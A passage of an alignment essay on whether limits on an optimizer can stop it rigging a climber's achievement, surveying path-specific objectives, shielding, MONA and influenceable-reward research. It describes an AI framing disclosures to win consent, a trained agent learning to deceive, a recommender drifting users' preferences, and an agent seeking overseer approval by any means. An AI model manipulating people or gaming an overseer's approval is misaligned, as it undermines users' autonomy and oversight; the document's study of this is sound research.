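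The optimizer still differs from the guide, who explains his plan as well as he can and waits to see what his client thinks. The optimizer can predict how Mara will react to each accurate description of its plan. She might agree if she hears that the route suits her strengths, but refuse if she hears that the optimizer has left her a 1% chance of failing. Even if it has to tell her everything, it will choose the order, wording and timing that make her most likely to agree and then try hard. The designer could require it to disclose that choice too, but it would choose how to disclose it in the same way.

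## Whether limits on the optimizer can exclude rigging

Every test of Mara's contribution leaves the optimizer free to look for the surest way to pass it. A designer could instead limit how the optimizer makes decisions, for example by restricting what it may predict, setting rules it must follow or choosing which effects of its acts count towards its score. *Free to Optimize* uses an example about money to explain why someone might want such limits.

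### The gift of $250

An AI predicts that a person will earn $999,750 if left alone. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it hands her $250 and leaves. She then earns the predicted $999,750. Yudkowsky asks how far she has lived by her own strength, and gives two answers.

On an accounting view, she made 99.975% of the money and the AI supplied the other 0.025%. On a steering view, her role depends on what would have happened if she had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen her inaction and given her the full $1,000,000. She would have ended up with that amount either way, so she wasn't really steering her own future.

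The two views differ on what would happen if she did nothing. On the accounting view, the gift is fixed because the AI has already handed over $250 and gone, so she would have only $250 if she stopped working. On the steering view, the gift could change too, because the AI chose it by predicting her decision, and a different decision would have meant a different prediction. Yudkowsky connects this with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone and leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Players who take only the closed box are using the same reasoning as in the steering view.

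The table shows the person's total under four policies, assuming that the AI always predicts her correctly.

| The AI's policy | Total if she works | Total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give her $250 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Give her $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
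| Top her up to $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

On the steering view, an AI that gives her a flat $1,000,000 interferes with her life less than one that tops her up with $250. Yudkowsky's imaginary speaker accepts this, though it sounds odd. The flat gift helps her more, but every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to her total.

If she works, the first two policies lead to the same gift, the same work and the same total. An authorship condition that depends only on those three things therefore gives the same result for a top-up as for a flat gift of $250. To distinguish them, the objective must also depend on how the AI reached its decision.

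Commenters on the essay suggested a simpler version, in which the objective depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard, and on whether the results would have differed in proportion to her effort. The last column of the table measures roughly this. An inspector could estimate it without understanding the AI's reasoning, by running the AI on many simulated people and recording the gifts.

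*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of dependence. A policy "responds to" a variable if setting that variable to some other value could change the decision. A top-up responds to how hard the person is going to work, while a flat gift doesn't. The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's later grades, and the predictor uses the school as an input. The most accurate predictor therefore responds to race even though race isn't an input. Withholding the school from the predictor removes the incentive to respond to race.

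A designer could similarly hide information about Mara from the optimizer, so that it couldn't choose a week or a route to suit her. This would be difficult with a powerful optimizer, which might infer a lot about her from the size of her boots and the books she borrows. Everitt and colleagues warn of such unanticipated correlations. Even an optimizer that knew nothing about Mara could send her up in the week when most climbers succeed.

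Measuring the difference her effort makes wouldn't exclude tailoring either, because a tailored climb, unlike a top-up, still depends on her effort. That is why it did so well on the dependence score.

### Moving the choice up a level

The money example suggests a more general argument, which Yudkowsky doesn't make, about any condition meant to exclude tailoring.

Suppose first that the condition covers only Mara and her climb, not why she faces the circumstances she does. She might meet it with probability 0.2 in one week, 0.5 in another and 0.8 in a third. Her overall probability is the average, 0.5, if the week is picked at random, and 0.8 if the optimizer picks it. The best of several options is always better than their average unless they are all equal, so the optimizer gains by tailoring the circumstances whenever they affect the probability, however carefully the condition is worded.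 This is why a tailored climb can pass the tests of dependence, actual causation and skill, none of which covers how the week was chosen.

Suppose instead that the condition forbids the optimizer from choosing circumstances because of their effect on Mara's success. This needs a definition of "because". *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes one that other researchers developed for causal models. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The optimizer steers Mara towards the clear week, but if she were certain to succeed in any week, it would be willing to let her choose any of them, so her success is its reason for steering her. A weather service would publish the same forecast whether or not she was going to succeed, so her success is not its reason for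 publishing.

Under this ban the optimizer can't pick Mara's week, but it might still pick the rule that assigns weeks to climbers. A permit office could assign them by application date, surname or age. The optimizer can predict which rule would give Mara the clear week, adopt that rule and then apply it without considering her again. If the designer extends the ban to rules, the optimizer can choose who writes them, and it can get around each further extension in the same way, by tailoring a choice one level up.

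The designer could try to ban it at every level at once, so that the optimizer may never choose anything because it makes Mara's success more likely. As a clause in the objective, this would lead to the loop described earlier, in which helpful options score higher only if the optimizer doesn't pick them for that reason. As a separate prohibition, it would exclude tailoring. But Mara's success would then never give the optimizer a reason to prefer one option to another. It might have other goals, such as making accurate forecasts, and the ban would limit how it pursued them. Her achievement would be a constraint on the optimizer's behaviour and no longer its goal. (The rule against secretly managing other people's projects, which honouring self-authorship seemed to require, is a constraint of this kind.)

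A designer therefore can't both make Mara's success the optimizer's goal and exclude tailoring completely. This doesn't show that tailoring at a higher level would work well. An optimizer that chooses a rule for thousands of climbers has much less control over Mara than one that chooses her week, and a designer might accept that much control.

### Stable and understandable rules

Yudkowsky's own suggestion is about rules. He says he was puzzled that courts follow precedent until he learned that the usual justification is predictability. People can sign contracts and make plans if they know how a court will rule. On this account, the law aims to give people a predictable environment in which to improve their own lives, rather than to make the world perfect.

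Gravity is an even better example. People understand that it doesn't change for individuals, so instead of praying for an exception when they fly, they learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough to work with, and otherwise not interfering. He offers this as a lower bound on how good any solution people adopt should be.

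In Mara's world, one such rule might be that every storm gives six hours' warning. It would apply to every climber and wouldn't change if Mara slacked or struggled. Stable rules therefore exclude top-ups and backstops, which depend on how she is doing. She could also plan around stable rules.

Rules also limit how much tailoring is possible. Choosing one of 1,024 rules conveys log2 1,024 = 10 bits of information, whereas giving each of a million people whichever of two settings suits them better takes a million bits. Suppose each person has an independent 0.30 chance of succeeding under each rule, and the optimizer knows exactly who would succeed under which. An average rule produces 300,000 successes, and the best of the 1,024 produces only about 301,500, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over so many people.

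This protects the population much better than it protects Mara. Stable rules prevent favouritism only if the optimizer's goal doesn't favour anyone. An optimizer whose only goal was Mara's success would almost certainly find a rule under which she succeeded. With just eleven rules to choose from, a choice that takes about 3.5 bits, it would have a 98% chance of finding one. With all 1,024, it would have a 92% chance of finding a rule under which Mara and four of her friends all succeeded.

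The calculation also assumes that each rule helps some people and not others at random, but a rule could help everyone. If one rule gave every mountain calm weather all summer, it might raise each person's chance to 0.9 and produce 900,000 successes. Choosing this rule over an ordinary one takes a single bit. The optimizer would have chosen the rule because people succeed under it, even though it wouldn't have tailored anything to Mara in particular.

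Few people would call it rigging if a park authority similarly made a mountain easier to climb by cutting a path. Climbing it would be a smaller achievement, but Mara would know this and could look for a harder mountain. She would have more reason to complain if the optimizer had made every mountain easy, because there would be no harder one to find.

The figure of 10 bits depends on somebody else writing a short list of rules. An optimizer that writes its own rules can put much more information into them. In the comments, Yudkowsky proposes that one person should be able to read all of the law in a month, with eight hours of sleep a night. At 250 words a minute, that allows about 7 million words, enough for a seven-word clause about each of a million people. The rules would therefore also have to be general. Another reader pointed out that the economist F. A. Hayek had already argued for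 a legal environment that is both predictable and "isonomic", meaning that the same law applies to everyone. Even general rules leave loopholes, because a rule about everybody born in a certain valley on 3 May is general in form but might apply only to Mara.

Readers also disagreed about whether good rules would be enough. One compared the proposal to government benefits and said he would much prefer fixed payments under published conditions to an official who decided case by case how much he deserved, or who tried to improve him. Another wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [Friendly AI] dreams up", which is the argument about levels. People already live within physical laws they had no say in, but unless a god designed those laws, nobody chose them for their effect on anyone's life.

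Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He adds that he is barred from programming this idea directly into an AI, because he thinks designers should set up a process for working out what humanity would want on reflection instead of imposing their personal values. The economist Robin Hanson replied that "even very meta loves are loves", since someone who chooses such a process is still acting on his own values. Yudkowsky answered that a person who divides a pie into three shares isn't on the same moral level as one who seizes the whole pie, even though both do what they value.

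Both points apply to Mara. Moving up a level still leaves the optimizer with a choice, as Hanson would expect, but it can greatly reduce how much of her life that choice controls.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

Another approach lets the optimizer deal with individual cases but gives it no credit for certain effects of its actions. It relies on the concept of what Everitt and colleagues call an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has when it can raise its score by influencing some part of the world. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that part of the world to the score.

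Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence what the user clicks on. The system may do well by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of what the original user would have clicked on, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

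Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be impossible or unethical to rank them, and an agent with a reason to change them could do a lot of damage. Mara's desires and character seem delicate for the same reasons.

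The method has three steps:

1. Separate the delicate part of the world, Z, from everything else.
2. Choose a default action, d, such as doing nothing, and work out how Z would develop after it.
3. Score each possible action, a, by what it would achieve if Z developed as it would after d.

Write Z(a) for the way the delicate part develops after action a, and U for the total reward. In simplified form, an ordinary agent maximizes

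U(a, Z(a)),

and an agent with a path-specific objective maximizes

U(a, Z(d)).

(The full version must also specify how the agent expects to act later.) In the second formula, the action can raise the score only through its effects on the rest of the world. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

The agent is free to affect Z but gains nothing by doing so, which Farquhar and colleagues interpret as having no intention to influence it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this interpretation by proving that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from the decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. Whether the agent intends to influence Z matters if Waller is right that a planned act earns less credit partly because someone else effectively intends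 it.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

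An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and collects 10. To apply the path-specific method, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and sets its default to "still on the path". The agent then evaluates the short way as if the person were still blocking it, even after a push. It expects to gain nothing from pushing, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1. A penalty of 11 for pushing would also work here, since 10 − 11 is less than 1, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

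If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. In one version, the agent had a 0.1 chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path. Its average reward was 1.43, higher than the 1 for always going the long way. With the penalty for barging included, the average was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues say that people will often want an agent to adapt to changes in this way. But this also means the agent can benefit from harm it did by accident.

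### Preferences that drift anyway

The second experiment used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Clicking on an article made users more likely to return, and being shown a topic made them more interested in it. The simulation trained a population of neural networks and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. A network that made its users more predictable could therefore get more clicks and be copied.

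Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They scored the networks using three different defaults for preferences. In the first, preferences stayed at their starting values. In the second, they developed as they would have under random recommendations, according to a simulation. In the third, each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

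All three slowed the drift in preferences, and the simulated default did slightly better than the others. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed them, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. An accurate system speeds this up by showing people the same topics repeatedly, whether or not it gains anything from the change.

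The method therefore needs a further condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A delicate part of the world is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But if the articles that most interest a user would also radicalize him, a system designed only to interest him would radicalize him as a side effect. Stability is hard to prove, although one example is enough to disprove it.

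The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in real life, because its designers chose how strongly articles change preferences. It does show that removing an incentive to change people doesn't necessarily leave them unchanged.

### Holding Mara's effort at its default

A designer could apply the method to Mara by treating her desires, beliefs and character as delicate, and so holding her probability of making a full effort at its default of 0.6. Suppose, as before, that shaping would raise this probability to 0.99, and that tailoring would raise, from 0.5 to 0.99, her chance of reaching the summit if she makes a full effort.

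| What the optimizer does | Ordinary score | Score with effort held at its default | Score with effort and circumstances held at their defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapes Mara | 0.495 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Tailors her circumstances | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.30 |
| Does both | 0.98 | 0.594 | 0.30 |

With effort held at its default, years of shaping add nothing to the score, so the optimizer won't choose shaping if it has any downside. Tailoring is still partly rewarded, because choosing a good week and route raises the score from 0.30 to 0.594. A hidden drone that nearly always got her up after a full effort would raise it by the same amount, so the designer would need a separate test to exclude backstops.

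The change also removes the optimizer's reason for hiding from Mara that failure is almost impossible. The score uses 0.6 whatever she knows, so telling her does not affect the score. A designer who wanted the optimizer to tell her would have to require that separately.

But an optimizer that can't gain by raising Mara's effort also loses nothing by lowering it. Suppose the surest route is so dull that she would make a full effort only 20% of the time. Her real chance of a self-authored climb would fall to 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.20, which is worse than if the optimizer had left her alone. The score would still be 0.594, so the optimizer would choose that route. As with the earlier problem of stability, the method suits Mara only if she stays enthusiastic when the optimizer doesn't take her enthusiasm into account.

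A designer could go further and treat Mara's circumstances as delicate too. Every option in the table then scores 0.30, as the last column shows. Tailoring no longer raises the score, but the optimizer also has no reason to prefer any of these options. This result follows from the argument about levels, since the objective gives the optimizer less guidance as the designer excludes more ways of influencing Mara's success.

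As a compromise, the designer could deliberately leave some routes to Mara's success open. For example, the designer could hold her motivation and circumstances at their defaults but count improvements in her skill. If lessons would raise her chance of success after a full effort from 0.5 to 0.7, they would raise the score from 0.30 to 0.42. The optimizer would then have a reason to teach her but no reason to pick her week or make her fearless.

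This seems closer to what Mara wants than anything that treats all influence alike. The optimizer would still plan its lessons carefully, and might build a copy of the hard sections for her to rehearse hundreds of times. Climbers already rehearse difficult moves, and most would say that someone who learned a route this way had climbed it.

The compromise depends on separating skill from motivation. Lessons make people more confident, and a confident climber both climbs better and is more willing to start. The designer would have to decide which effects of confidence to count. Farquhar and colleagues list this sort of problem as a limitation of the method, because it is often unclear how to divide the real world into the variables of a diagram. They also say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

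The default of 0.6 is itself hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same Mara both with and without the optimizer. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step, so a designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. If the simulation is the optimizer's own model of Mara, the designer has to trust the optimizer to calculate its own score.

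The designer also has to choose when the default starts. If each new decision takes Mara's current motivation as the starting point, side effects can build up. The optimizer might make her slightly keener every month without aiming to, much as the recommender changed its users. If the default is always a Mara who has never met the optimizer, side effects can't accumulate in the score, but the score will describe the real Mara less and less well. Asking what she would have said without the optimizer's influence, which Armstrong and colleagues proposed for riggable learning, has the same drawback, and Farquhar and colleagues treat that proposal as a special case of their method.

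### Later work on limiting influence

Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific objectives against deception in two very simple games. In the first, an agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak agent that pretends to be strong by defending gets 2 points, compared with 1 for retreating. Without any safeguard, the agent learned to pretend.

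The researchers applied the path-specific method by removing the agent's influence on its opponent from the agent's training. The agent then had nothing to gain by pretending, and it learned to be honest. In the second game, however, the agent could earn points only by influencing another player's decision, honestly or not, so it learned nothing once that influence was removed. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the method stops an agent from teaching and persuading as well as from deceiving. A designer therefore can't remove all the optimizer's influence on Mara and still expect it to be a good instructor.

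They preferred a safeguard called shielding, which checks each proposed policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the new one fails. With a shield, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But a shield needs an exact definition of what it is meant to prevent. They had one for deception, and the games were small enough to check every case. A shield against rigging would need an equally exact definition of authorship, which the designer lacked to begin with.

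Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight objectives for an AI that can change what people want. They place the method of Farquhar and colleagues in a group that evaluates results by the preferences people would have had without the AI. They show that such an objective can still reward unwelcome influence, using an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to become one, and he would then hate it. The best policy according to the preferences he would have had without the AI is still to make him a poet and keep him one. An optimizer that used the preferences Mara would have had without its influence might likewise push her into a life of climbing that she came to dislike.

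Another objective in the comparison requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. A third objective allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Carroll and colleagues illustrate its limits with Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories now, but would always want to see them after the change. Nothing the AI could show him would satisfy both versions of him, so it again has to do nothing.

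Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. This supports the claim that a ban strong enough to exclude tailoring leaves the optimizer with little to do, but the support is limited because the examples are tiny and were built to bring out the flaws of particular objectives. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

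A different kind of limit restricts how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning. *MONA* (2025) uses the same test for incentives as Everitt and colleagues. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control the next state and all later ones, but the paper proves that an agent trained by its method has an incentive to control only the immediate state and its rewards. One of those rewards is approval from an overseer, who can consider the longer term. An optimizer trained this way would have no incentive of its own to give Mara a book today so that she would be brave enough to climb in three years.

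The optimizer would still recommend the book if the overseer approved of making Mara braver. The overseer would then be doing the long-term planning, so the choice would again have moved to a different level. The optimizer would also have an incentive to win the overseer's approval by whatever means worked within a single step. Carroll and colleagues give an example of how planning only one step ahead can encourage bad influence: clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. But a human overseer can't predict Mara nearly as well as the optimizer can, so if the overseer did all the long-term planning, her life would be tailored only about as much as a teacher tailors a pupil's.
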